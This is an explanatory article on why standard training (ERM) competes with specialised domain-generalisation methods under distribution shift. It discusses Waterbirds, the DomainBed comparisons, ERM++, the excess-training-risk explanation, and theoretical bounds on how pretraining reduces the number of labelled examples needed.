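# Why Standard Training Competes with Specialised Methods under Distribution Shift: The Roles of Pretraining and Data Augmentation

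## What is distribution shift, and what is the simple baseline?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. For example, a tumour detector may be trained on tissue slides prepared in three hospitals and then used in a fourth, where the laboratory stains its slides differently. Most machine-learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, accuracy usually drops, sometimes by a lot. Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods to limit the drop. The usual baseline for these methods is ordinary training, which does nothing specific to handle shift but has proved surprisingly hard to beat.

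There are different kinds of distribution shift. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe training data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or drawing styles. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ and makes up a share $q_d$ of the mixture. Sometimes the test data come from a domain absent from training, as when a model learns from photographs and paintings and then has to label sketches. Learning from several labelled domains to predict well on an unseen one is called domain generalisation. In other cases, every test domain appears in training but the shares change, so a group with 1% of the training examples may make up most of the test data. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift.

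Both kinds of shift can lower accuracy. In the WILDS tumour task, a standard model scored 93.2% on held-out patches of tissue from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from another hospital. In a task of spotting toxic online comments, accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst-served demographic group. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the first problem to the fact that no dataset can cover every possible input, and the second to the biases that collected data carry from the world they come from.

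### Empirical risk minimisation

The technical name for standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM picks the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\text{average loss of } f = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

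The "risk" is the expected loss over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute that, so we use the average loss over the sample instead, which is why the risk is called "empirical". Every example counts equally, whichever domain it came from. With a large enough sample, the average is a good guide to the risk on future examples if they come from the same distribution, but not necessarily if they come from a different one.

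*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits the predictor into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The function $\phi$ turns an input into a vector of features, called its representation, and the classifier $w$, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into a label. ERM on a neural network normally adjusts both at once.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a small dataset that shows what can go wrong. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

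| Group | Training examples | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

The bird's shape and plumage are core features because they predict the label everywhere. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in this training set but not reliably elsewhere. The 240 birds on the "wrong" background are the minority examples.

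Consider a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training examples right, or 95.0%. On either minority group it gets nothing right. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst, and for this rule it is 0%. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and there the rule would score 50%. (Published averages for Waterbirds weight the four groups by their training shares, which would put the rule back at 95%.)

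ERM does better than the background rule, though its average accuracy is only slightly higher. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. After one pass through the data, its worst-group accuracy was only 7.1% in training and 6.7% in testing, close to what the background rule would achieve. By the end of training, it classified every training example correctly, including the minority examples, and reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on the test set. Some of what it learned from the minority examples therefore carried over to new birds, but much of it did not. Fitting an example through details peculiar to it, which do not help with new examples, is called memorisation.

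### Four specialised methods

The best-known specialised methods change the ERM objective, and they use information that ERM ignores.

Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) on Waterbirds. This method minimises the average loss of the worst group, $\min_f \max_g \mathbb{E}_{g}[\ell(f(x), y)]$, instead of the average loss over all examples. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss. It needs a group label for every training example, which for Waterbirds means labelling the background as well as the bird, but it needs no group labels at test time.

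*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. The practical version adds the squared gradient $\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\|^2$ as a penalty to the loss $R^e$ of each environment $e$. The penalty is large when rescaling the predictor $\Phi$ would lower the loss in that environment. IRM needs training data sorted into environments where the spurious relation varies in strength, such as one country where 80% of cow photographs show green pasture and another where 90% do.

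CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between the feature covariances of two domains. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed this version for developers who have labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain. Domain generalisation benchmarks usually match the feature means too, and they apply the penalty only between training domains, so the only extra information it needs is a domain label for each training example.

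*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced domain-adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that predicts an input's domain from its representation. The network learns a representation that lowers the label loss and raises the domain classifier's loss, so that the representation carries less information about the domain. Like CORAL, the method originally needed labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but in domain generalisation it uses domain labels on the training set instead of unlabelled target data.

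Each method assumes that something stays constant between domains, and that assumption can be wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the distribution of the core feature may change between domains. If one nature reserve has far more waterbirds than another, a penalty that forces the two reserves' features to look alike discourages the model from using features that predict the label. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a related failure, in which methods that match feature distributions align the backgrounds but not the objects. Some existing adaptation methods did worse than ERM on its spurious-correlation benchmarks.

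### Pretraining and data augmentation

In published comparisons, "ERM" usually involves more than the formula above. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on Waterbirds had already been trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 classes, so it did not start from random weights. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, about 267 times as many as the Waterbirds training set. Training on a large general dataset before training on the task of interest is called pretraining.

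A developer can then adapt the pretrained network by full fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights on the task data, or by linear probing, which freezes the representation $\phi$ and trains only a new final layer. Linear probing can reweight the features that the network already computes but cannot add new ones. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that, for a simplified linear network with good pretrained features and a large shift, full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on the shifted data while doing better on the original distribution.

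Data augmentation means training on altered copies of examples whose labels should stay correct. Mirroring a photo of a gull keeps its label correct, but mirroring the letter b turns it into a d, so every augmentation relies on an assumption about the task. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on Waterbirds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes, and turned one image in ten grey. They note that augmentation may matter especially for domain generalisation, since some alterations approximate the differences between domains.

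Both ingredients affect sample complexity, the number of labelled examples a method needs to reach a given error. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that can already tell a duck from a sparrow might need only a few of these to learn that the background is unreliable. A network trained from scratch must also learn what a duck looks like, using images in which the background predicts the label 95% of the time.

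### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of very different kinds and plotted each model's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy after a shift. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, so a model's original accuracy closely predicted its accuracy after the shift. For CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, and a newly collected test set called CIFAR-10.2, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years and the region where models did worst, the figure was 98.4%. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

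Even with a line of this sort, accuracy is usually lower after a shift than before. But the line means that whatever improves ordinary accuracy also tends to improve accuracy under shift, and ERM is good at improving ordinary accuracy.

The pattern has exceptions. On the tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features can make the relation negative. The pattern may also fail for worst-group accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports that when the shift changed how labels were distributed across data sources, worst-group accuracy before the shift did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it. ImageNet-pretrained networks stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images,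 but followed a different one for wildlife photographs from camera traps.

The line makes it possible to separate robustness from general quality. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what the trend predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

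Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy of standard models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$. They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. If the trend predicts 70% for the first and 78% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second of −2, even though the second is more accurate on both test sets.

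An intervention can therefore raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. These networks averaged 6.7 points above the trend on small changes between video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate under this shift than the same networks without adversarial training.

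Across 204 ImageNet models, most robustness techniques provided little or no robustness to natural distribution shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but its gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23 points. Dataset size does not seem to be what matters. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the number of training examples, while keeping their distribution constant, does not change effective robustness.

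### The puzzle

A specialised method clearly helps on Waterbirds. After tuning, GroupDRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy against 63.7% for ERM, though its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower. This advantage tends to disappear on other benchmarks. Koh and colleagues found that CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO generally did not improve on ERM across WILDS, except on the toxic comments dataset, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found carefully tuned ERM competitive on the standard domain generalisation datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most previously reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

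Why should a method that assumes identical training and test distributions compete when they differ? A theorem that Ganin and colleagues take as their starting point makes the question sharper. With high probability, error on a new domain is at most the sum of four terms:

- the error on the training sample
- a sampling term, which shrinks as the sample grows
- a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart
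- the combined error, on both domains, of the best single classifier for the two

ERM minimises the first term, the training error, and more data reduces the second. ERM's objective does not address the other two, the distance between the domains and the combined error. Domain-adversarial training is designed to reduce the distance directly. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, and a representation that hides the domain by discarding too much information can increase the training error and the combined error while reducing the distance.

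Standard training can match GroupDRO partly because a large network can fit every training example perfectly. This minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so GroupDRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point with each method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and both methods reached 41.1% worst-group test accuracy. GroupDRO did much better only when strong regularisation or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example.

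That explains a tie, but 41.1% is a poor score, and the explanation doesn't show why ERM should do well anywhere. The remaining possible explanations are pretraining and data augmentation, which usually accompany ERM. Pretraining on a million varied photographs could lower several terms of the bound before training on the task begins, and augmentation could bring the training images closer to those of the new domain. Either would help any training objective used afterwards and leave less for a specialised penalty to improve.

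## Does standard training match specialised methods when both are tuned equally?

When both are tuned equally, standard training (ERM) matches specialised methods to within about a percentage point of accuracy on the standard image benchmarks. The main evidence comes from DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020 because published results were hard to compare. Papers used different datasets, networks and tuning, and some did not describe their tuning, so a new method could look better than ERM only because its inventors had tuned it more carefully.

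### The DomainBed comparison

The first version of DomainBed has nine algorithms. Five are ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL and domain-adversarial training. The other four are a variant of domain-adversarial training that matches features within each class; MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), which matches feature distributions using a different distance; Mixup, which trains on blends of images from two domains; and MLDG, which simulates a change of domain during training.

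For each of seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the held-out one. For each algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty), trained a network with each combination and picked one using a fixed rule. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives accuracy on the held-out domains when the rule uses only data from the training domains.

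| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how a digit's colour relates to its label | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | the angle of the digit | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | the photo collection | 77.4 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product photos, ordinary photos | 67.5 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
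| Terra Incognita | the location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 46.4 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from photos to quick doodles | 41.2 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |

Mixup, at 67.1%, was the only other method ahead of ERM. GroupDRO came last, 1.5 points behind ERM, but about 1.1 of those points come from DomainNet alone. On the other six datasets, it trails ERM by an average of 0.4 points.

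The 2021 conference version extended the study to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. Average accuracy was 66.6% for ERM, 67.5% for CORAL and 64.8% for GroupDRO, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Equal conditions mattered on PACS. RSC, a method that repeatedly suppresses a network's most active features, had a published score of 87.8%, compared with ERM's 85.5%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC with the same network and tuning budget as ERM, it scored 85.2%. They accept that a stronger implementation of some method might still beat ERM.

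The ties also result partly from how the methods are designed. Several specialised methods add a penalty to the ERM loss, so they reduce to ERM as the penalty weight approaches zero. If the penalty does not help, good tuning should give such a method roughly the same score as ERM.

### Choosing settings without test data

In ordinary supervised learning, a developer tunes on a validation set from the same distribution as the test data. Domain generalisation offers no such set, because the test domain is unknown. Any way of choosing hyperparameters therefore assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and the developer has no means of checking the assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete, and they compared three rules:

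- *Training-domain validation* sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on these held-out parts, pooled together. It assumes that test examples resemble training examples.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains again with each training domain held out in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
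- *Test-domain validation* picks the settings on data from the test domain itself. This is not a fair benchmark, but it indicates what a better rule might achieve. Each of the 20 networks gets one check, at the end of training.

ERM averaged 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under the three rules. This 5.1-point spread is three times the gap between the best and worst algorithms under training-domain validation. In the first version, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point under any rule. The conference version makes the same claim, but in its results CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% to 63.2%).

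A longer hyperparameter search does not seem to solve the problem of choosing a good network. On PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried 100 random settings for ERM instead of 20. The score barely changed with training-domain validation (85.5% to 85.2%) but rose with test-domain validation (86.7% to 88.0%). The longer search produced some better networks, but selecting by accuracy on the training domains missed them.

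### The exception: Colored MNIST

One dataset, Colored MNIST, does show a large advantage for a specialised method. The shape of each handwritten digit agrees with a binary label 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or blue, and the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in a second and 10% in a third. IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy and ERM 58.5% with test-domain validation, but both averaged about 52% with training-domain validation.

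The reason is clearest when the third domain, with its reversed colours, is the test domain. On the two training domains, a rule that uses only colour is right about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a rule that uses only shape. On the test domain, the colour rule's accuracy drops to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%. Validation on the training domains therefore favours networks that use colour, whatever algorithm produced them.

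Per-domain results in the conference version fit this account. Under training-domain validation, ERM and IRM both scored about 10% on the reversed domain. Under test-domain validation, IRM scored 58.5% on that domain and ERM scored 28.7%, while their scores on the other two domains differed by less than half a point. So IRM can produce a network that relies much more on shape, but a developer without reversed-colour data cannot identify it among the 20 networks.

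Leave-one-domain-out validation gives even worse results. ERM's average on Colored MNIST fell to 34.2%, which accounts for most of its lower overall average under that rule. This is probably because the rule selects settings under which the network learns nothing when the reversed domain is among the training domains. In that case, a network that learns colour from one training domain scores about 10% on the other, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. In the conference version, ERM indeed scored 50% on both of the test domains where this applies.

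ERM probably does poorly on Colored MNIST more because the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next than because the networks had no pretraining or augmentation. In the other six datasets, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, the images change but the correct label for a given image most likely does not. The networks for Rotated MNIST also had no pretraining or augmentation, yet every algorithm in the first version scored about 98% on it.

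### What made the baseline strong?

ERM in DomainBed did better than ERM in earlier papers, and in the first version it beat the best published result on all four datasets compared. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes:

- a larger network, ResNet-50, where most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18
- strong data augmentation
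- careful tuning of hyperparameters
- more data in Rotated MNIST, where earlier work had built every domain from the same 1,000 digits

The list of four causes omits pretraining, presumably because the earlier work also used pretrained networks. The main comparison cannot separate the effects of the four causes because every algorithm had the same network, augmentation and tuning budget. It shows that ERM performs about as well as the specialised methods when all the algorithms use pretraining and augmentation, but not what would happen without these.

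The conference version adds a small ablation, an experiment that removes components to measure their effect. It covers two of the four suspects:

| Average accuracy of ERM | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| With augmentation | 62.8 | 66.6 |

These averages include the two MNIST datasets, on which neither the network nor the augmentation changed, so they understate both effects. Over the other five datasets, the larger network adds about 5 points and augmentation adds about 0.7. With ResNet-50, augmentation raised accuracy on Terra Incognita from 41.5% to 46.1% and on PACS from 83.2% to 85.5%, but slightly lowered it on the other three.

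Augmentation may matter more than this comparison suggests, because both networks had already been pretrained on ImageNet with augmentation. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, the pretrained weights already contain part of the benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not test networks without pretraining, but they suggested that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on domain generalisation.

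### ERM++

That suggestion has not held up well, and DomainBed's baseline could be improved. DomainBed tuned the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) left these at their default values and changed settings that DomainBed had fixed. It still minimised the ordinary average loss over training examples.

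The largest gain came from averaging the network's weights during training, instead of keeping only the final weights. Teterwak and colleagues also trained until validation accuracy stopped improving, then retrained for that length on the training and validation data together. They used a warm start, which trains the new final layer for a few hundred steps before the other weights change. They replaced the usual ImageNet weights with weights from AugMix, a pretraining recipe that mixes augmented copies of each image and trains the network to give consistent predictions on them. Finally, they used statistics from the new training data in batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network.

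The next table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the five non-MNIST datasets. It also shows how much accuracy drops when each change alone is left out of the full recipe, because the gain from a change depends on what is already in place.

| Change | Average after adding it | Drop if missing from the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with unfrozen batch normalisation | 63.7 | 0.6 (batch normalisation frozen) |
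| Weight averaging | 66.0 | 3.0 |
| Retraining on all the data | 66.5 | 1.2 |
| Warm start | 67.3 | 0.2 |
| Automatic training length | 67.6 | 0.5 |
| AugMix weights | 68.9 | 1.3 |

The older ERM baseline scored 64.2% on these datasets, so the recipe added 4.7 points, far more than the differences between ERM and CORAL in DomainBed. ERM++ also beat the best earlier combination of specialised methods overall, which scored 68.1%, but was behind it on VLCS and Terra Incognita.

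This comparison is not quite equally tuned, since CORAL and the other older methods did not get the same recipe. SWAD, an earlier form of weight averaging, offers a partial check. It raised ERM from 64.2% to 66.9% and CORAL from 64.5% to 67.3%, so the small gap between them remained. MIRO, a method that keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained network, added 1.7 points to the old baseline but only 0.5 to ERM++.

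That last result makes sense if ERM++ already does much of what MIRO does. Weight averaging includes weights from early in training, when the network is still close to its pretrained state, and a warm start prevents large early updates from damaging the pretrained features. Teterwak and colleagues argue that preserving these features is valuable because pretraining data can resemble the test domain more than the training domains do. For example, a developer might pretrain on photographs, fine-tune on sketches and test on photographs.

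Their comparison of pretrained ResNet-50 weights also suggests that ImageNet accuracy is not the main influence on domain generalisation. Weights from a heavily tuned recipe called A1 were 80.4% accurate on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard weights, but their average accuracy on the domain generalisation datasets was 4.3 points lower. AugMix weights, at 79.0% on ImageNet, averaged 1.8 points higher than the standard ones on those datasets. Augmentation may therefore help during pretraining as well as during training on the task.

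Pretraining has an even larger effect with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. ERM++ raised this network's baseline from 61.1% to 78.6% when it started from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels. The same recipe gave 76.9% from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, and 65.3% from ImageNet weights. Much of the rise seems to come from the pretrained model, and some of it may come from benchmark images that also appear in web-scale pretraining data.

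### Do specialised penalties raise the training loss?

A different explanation locates the problem in the specialised methods themselves. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, start from a simple identity:

$$R_{\text{unseen}} = R_{\text{seen}} + (R_{\text{unseen}} - R_{\text{seen}})$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss, and the term in brackets is the generalisation gap. A penalty such as CORAL's is meant to shrink the gap. If it also makes the training loss harder to minimise, $R_{\text{seen}}$ goes up, and the total can be higher than with ERM.

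Across nine problems in the WILDS benchmark, Sener and Koltun find that CORAL had the smaller gap between original and shifted performance on seven, while ERM had the better score under shift on seven. On a satellite-image task, CORAL's accuracy in the worst region fell 24 points, from 55.0% on the original distribution to 31.0% under shift. ERM's fell 25.5 points, from 58.3% to 32.8%, so it was still more accurate under shift.

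To test the explanation, they changed how the optimiser handles the penalty. The usual approach minimises the sum of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the penalty. They minimise the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{Penalty}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

Nobody can enforce this exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm limits how far each update can differ from the ERM update. The limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ over training time $t$, so early updates can favour a low penalty and later ones approach ERM.

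Ordinary CORAL beat ERM under shift on only one of seven WILDS tasks. With the new optimiser, it was ahead on five and 0.1 points behind on a sixth. Some of these leads are uncertain. On the tumour slides, CORAL reached 75.2% against 70.3% for ERM, but scores varied by several points between runs. In DomainBed, where ERM averages 66.6%, the optimiser raised CORAL from 67.5% to 68.2% and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, from 65.6% to 67.7%. More than half of the VREx gain came from DomainNet, where it rose from 33.6% to 41.8%. ERM scores 40.9% there, so ordinary VREx was 7.3 points worse than plain training. In principle, tuning could have avoided this loss by making the penalty very weak, but evidently it did not.

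Excess training loss helps explain why some specialised methods fall behind ERM, but it does less to explain why they rarely get far ahead, since even the repaired CORAL led by only 1.6 points. The repair also slows training because it computes a separate gradient for every domain in a batch. On the tumour slides, one pass through the data took 72 minutes instead of 19. The repair cannot help when a low training loss depends on a spurious feature, as on Colored MNIST, where the repaired methods stayed at about 52%.

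Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured training loss alongside other possible causes. They split a model's test error into four parts:

- errors that the model already makes on the training domains
- further errors that remain on the test domains even with the best possible final layer for those domains
- further errors that appear when one final layer has to serve both training and test domains
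- further errors that arise because training did not find that shared final layer

The largest part of the error varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training, so excess training loss is only one of several causes. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the representation similar across the training domains but not on the test domain. On the tumour slides, making the representation similar across hospitals degraded it for slides from new hospitals. When Galstyan and colleagues froze the representation and worked only on the final layer, even basic methods improved significantly.

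### What theory predicts

Under some conditions, a tie should be expected. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) distinguishes predictors that receive only the input from predictors that also receive information about its domain. ERM and most domain generalisation methods for images produce the first kind. If the test domain is drawn at random from the same population as the training domains, the best input-only predictor is the one that is optimal for the pooled data. ERM approaches that predictor as the number of examples and domains grows, and no specialised method that reads only the input can beat that predictor on average. Information about the domain helps only if it changes the best prediction for a given input, which in DomainBed probably happens only in Colored MNIST. The argument is weaker in practice because DomainBed provides only two to five training domains,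 a very small sample.

In classical domain-adaptation theory, the four-term bound behind domain-adversarial training guarantees low error on a new domain only if, among other things, a classifier cannot easily tell the domains apart. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), tested whether this bound explains ERM's results. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS, using 100 hyperparameter settings for each choice of training domains, and estimated every term of the bound from each network's features.

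The theory's assumptions mostly held, since a single classifier could usually do well on both domains. But the bound was loose, and many networks predicted well on the new domain even though a classifier could easily separate its features from those of the training domains. A network therefore doesn't need to remove domain information from its features to predict well, which helps explain how ERM can succeed without trying to remove it. Validation accuracy on the training domains was a useful guide to accuracy on the new domain, but networks with the same validation accuracy still differed considerably on the new domain.

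Other quantities predicted those differences better, including the entropy of the network's predictions (how uncertain they are), measures based on Fisher information (how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the weights) and maximum mean discrepancy (the distance between domains that the MMD method minimises). The distance between domains may therefore matter, but not in the form the bound uses. Vedantam and colleagues had no theory for why these quantities work. They also computed them with unlabelled examples from the test domain, which a developer facing an unknown domain would not have.

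## How does pretraining reduce the number of labelled examples needed?

Pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples a task needs because the model can take its features from the pretrained network and use the labels only to learn how to combine them. The clearest example is linear regression, where the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the number of features. The same calculation shows how much a distribution shift raises that number and when extra data cannot help.

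### Labels and dimensions

Suppose that a label is a weighted sum of $d$ input features plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that a developer estimates the weights from $n$ examples by least squares. This is ERM with squared error as the loss. Because of the noise, every estimated weight is slightly wrong, and each one adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error on new examples. The excess error, meaning the error beyond the noise itself, is therefore about

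$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

With a noise variance of 1 and a target excess error of 0.1, a model with 2,000 raw input dimensions needs about 20,000 labels. If a pretrained network can turn the input into 20 features that contain everything relevant, about 200 labels are enough. (For normally distributed inputs the exact denominator is $n-d-1$, which changes the two figures to 22,001 and 221.)

A better method of estimating the 2,000 weights would not close this gap. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) proves that, when the linear model is correct, no method has a lower worst-case error over all possible weights than least squares. To use fewer labels, a developer needs information from another source, such as other tasks.

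### Learning the features from other tasks

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed a two-stage procedure that resembles pretraining followed by linear probing. The learner starts with $T$ source tasks, each with $n_1$ labelled examples. It fits one shared representation, which reduces the $d$ input dimensions to $k$, along with a separate linear predictor for each task. It then freezes the representation and fits a new linear predictor to $n_2$ examples of the target task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average excess error on the target task is at most about

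$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{kd}{c\,n_1T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the error from learning the representation, and every source example helps reduce it. The right-hand term is the least-squares error from before, with $k$ dimensions instead of $d$. The number $c$ measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. In every direction, the source inputs must vary at least $c$ times as much as the target inputs.

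In the example with 2,000 and 20 dimensions, with $c = 1$ and 40 source tasks of 100,000 examples each, learning the representation contributes 20 × 2,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.01 to the error, and 200 target labels contribute another 0.1. The four million source examples are 200 times as many as the target task would need on its own, so collecting them for a single task would be wasteful. Pretraining makes sense when the source labels already exist or many later tasks can reuse the representation.

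Du and colleagues note that their result also covers a single source task with many classes, provided the classes are diverse enough, so the 1,000 ImageNet classes can take the place of separate tasks. The representation doesn't have to be low-dimensional. The standard ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 features, more than the raw input in the example, but Du and colleagues also prove a bound for high-dimensional representations. Under that bound, pretraining saves more labelled examples when the source tasks mostly rely on fewer combinations of features. Pretraining gives those combinations more weight, and a regularised linear predictor then uses them more heavily than the rest.

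Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a similar bound that is not limited to squared error or linear predictors. With $t$ source tasks of $n$ examples each and $m$ examples of the new task, the excess error scales as

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H) + t\,C(\mathcal F)}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}}$$

Here $C(\mathcal H)$ is the complexity of the representation and $C(\mathcal F)$ that of the predictor on top of it. Learning the new task alone would give a bound with both complexities divided by $m$. With abundant source data, only the predictor's complexity affects how many new labels are needed. The square roots make this guarantee weaker than the one for least squares, since halving the error takes four times as many labels rather than twice.

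### When the assumptions fail

Both bounds assume that one representation suits all the tasks, including the new one. They also assume that the source tasks are diverse, and $\nu$ measures this diversity in the second bound. If no source task depends on some component of the representation, the source data contain no information about it, and Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin point out that transfer to a task that needs this component is impossible. For example, a network trained only to tell vehicles apart may have no features for plumage. Adding a few tasks involving birds might fix this, but adding more photographs of vehicles would not.

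A flawed representation limits how much extra target labels can help. A lemma in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) bounds the error of a linear predictor on a frozen representation by two terms. One term is proportional to the squared distance between the learned and true representations and does not shrink as the number of target labels grows.

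Suppose that this distance adds 0.05 to the error in the running example. The pretrained model then needs 400 labels to reach an error of 0.1, still far fewer than 20,000. But its error can never fall below 0.05, and the model trained on the raw inputs overtakes it at about 39,600 labels. Pretraining should therefore help most when labels are scarce, and linear probing may lose to training from scratch with enough labels.

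Full fine-tuning can correct the representation, though it is harder to analyse. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves and Boursier, 2026) studies a simple network on problems where only a few of many features matter. The pretrained weights indicate which features mattered before and whether their effects were positive or negative. When this information is right, ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning needs about as many examples as a weighted Lasso, a regression method with a penalty designed around the list of relevant features. Standard training can thus use information from pretraining even though its objective has no term for it.

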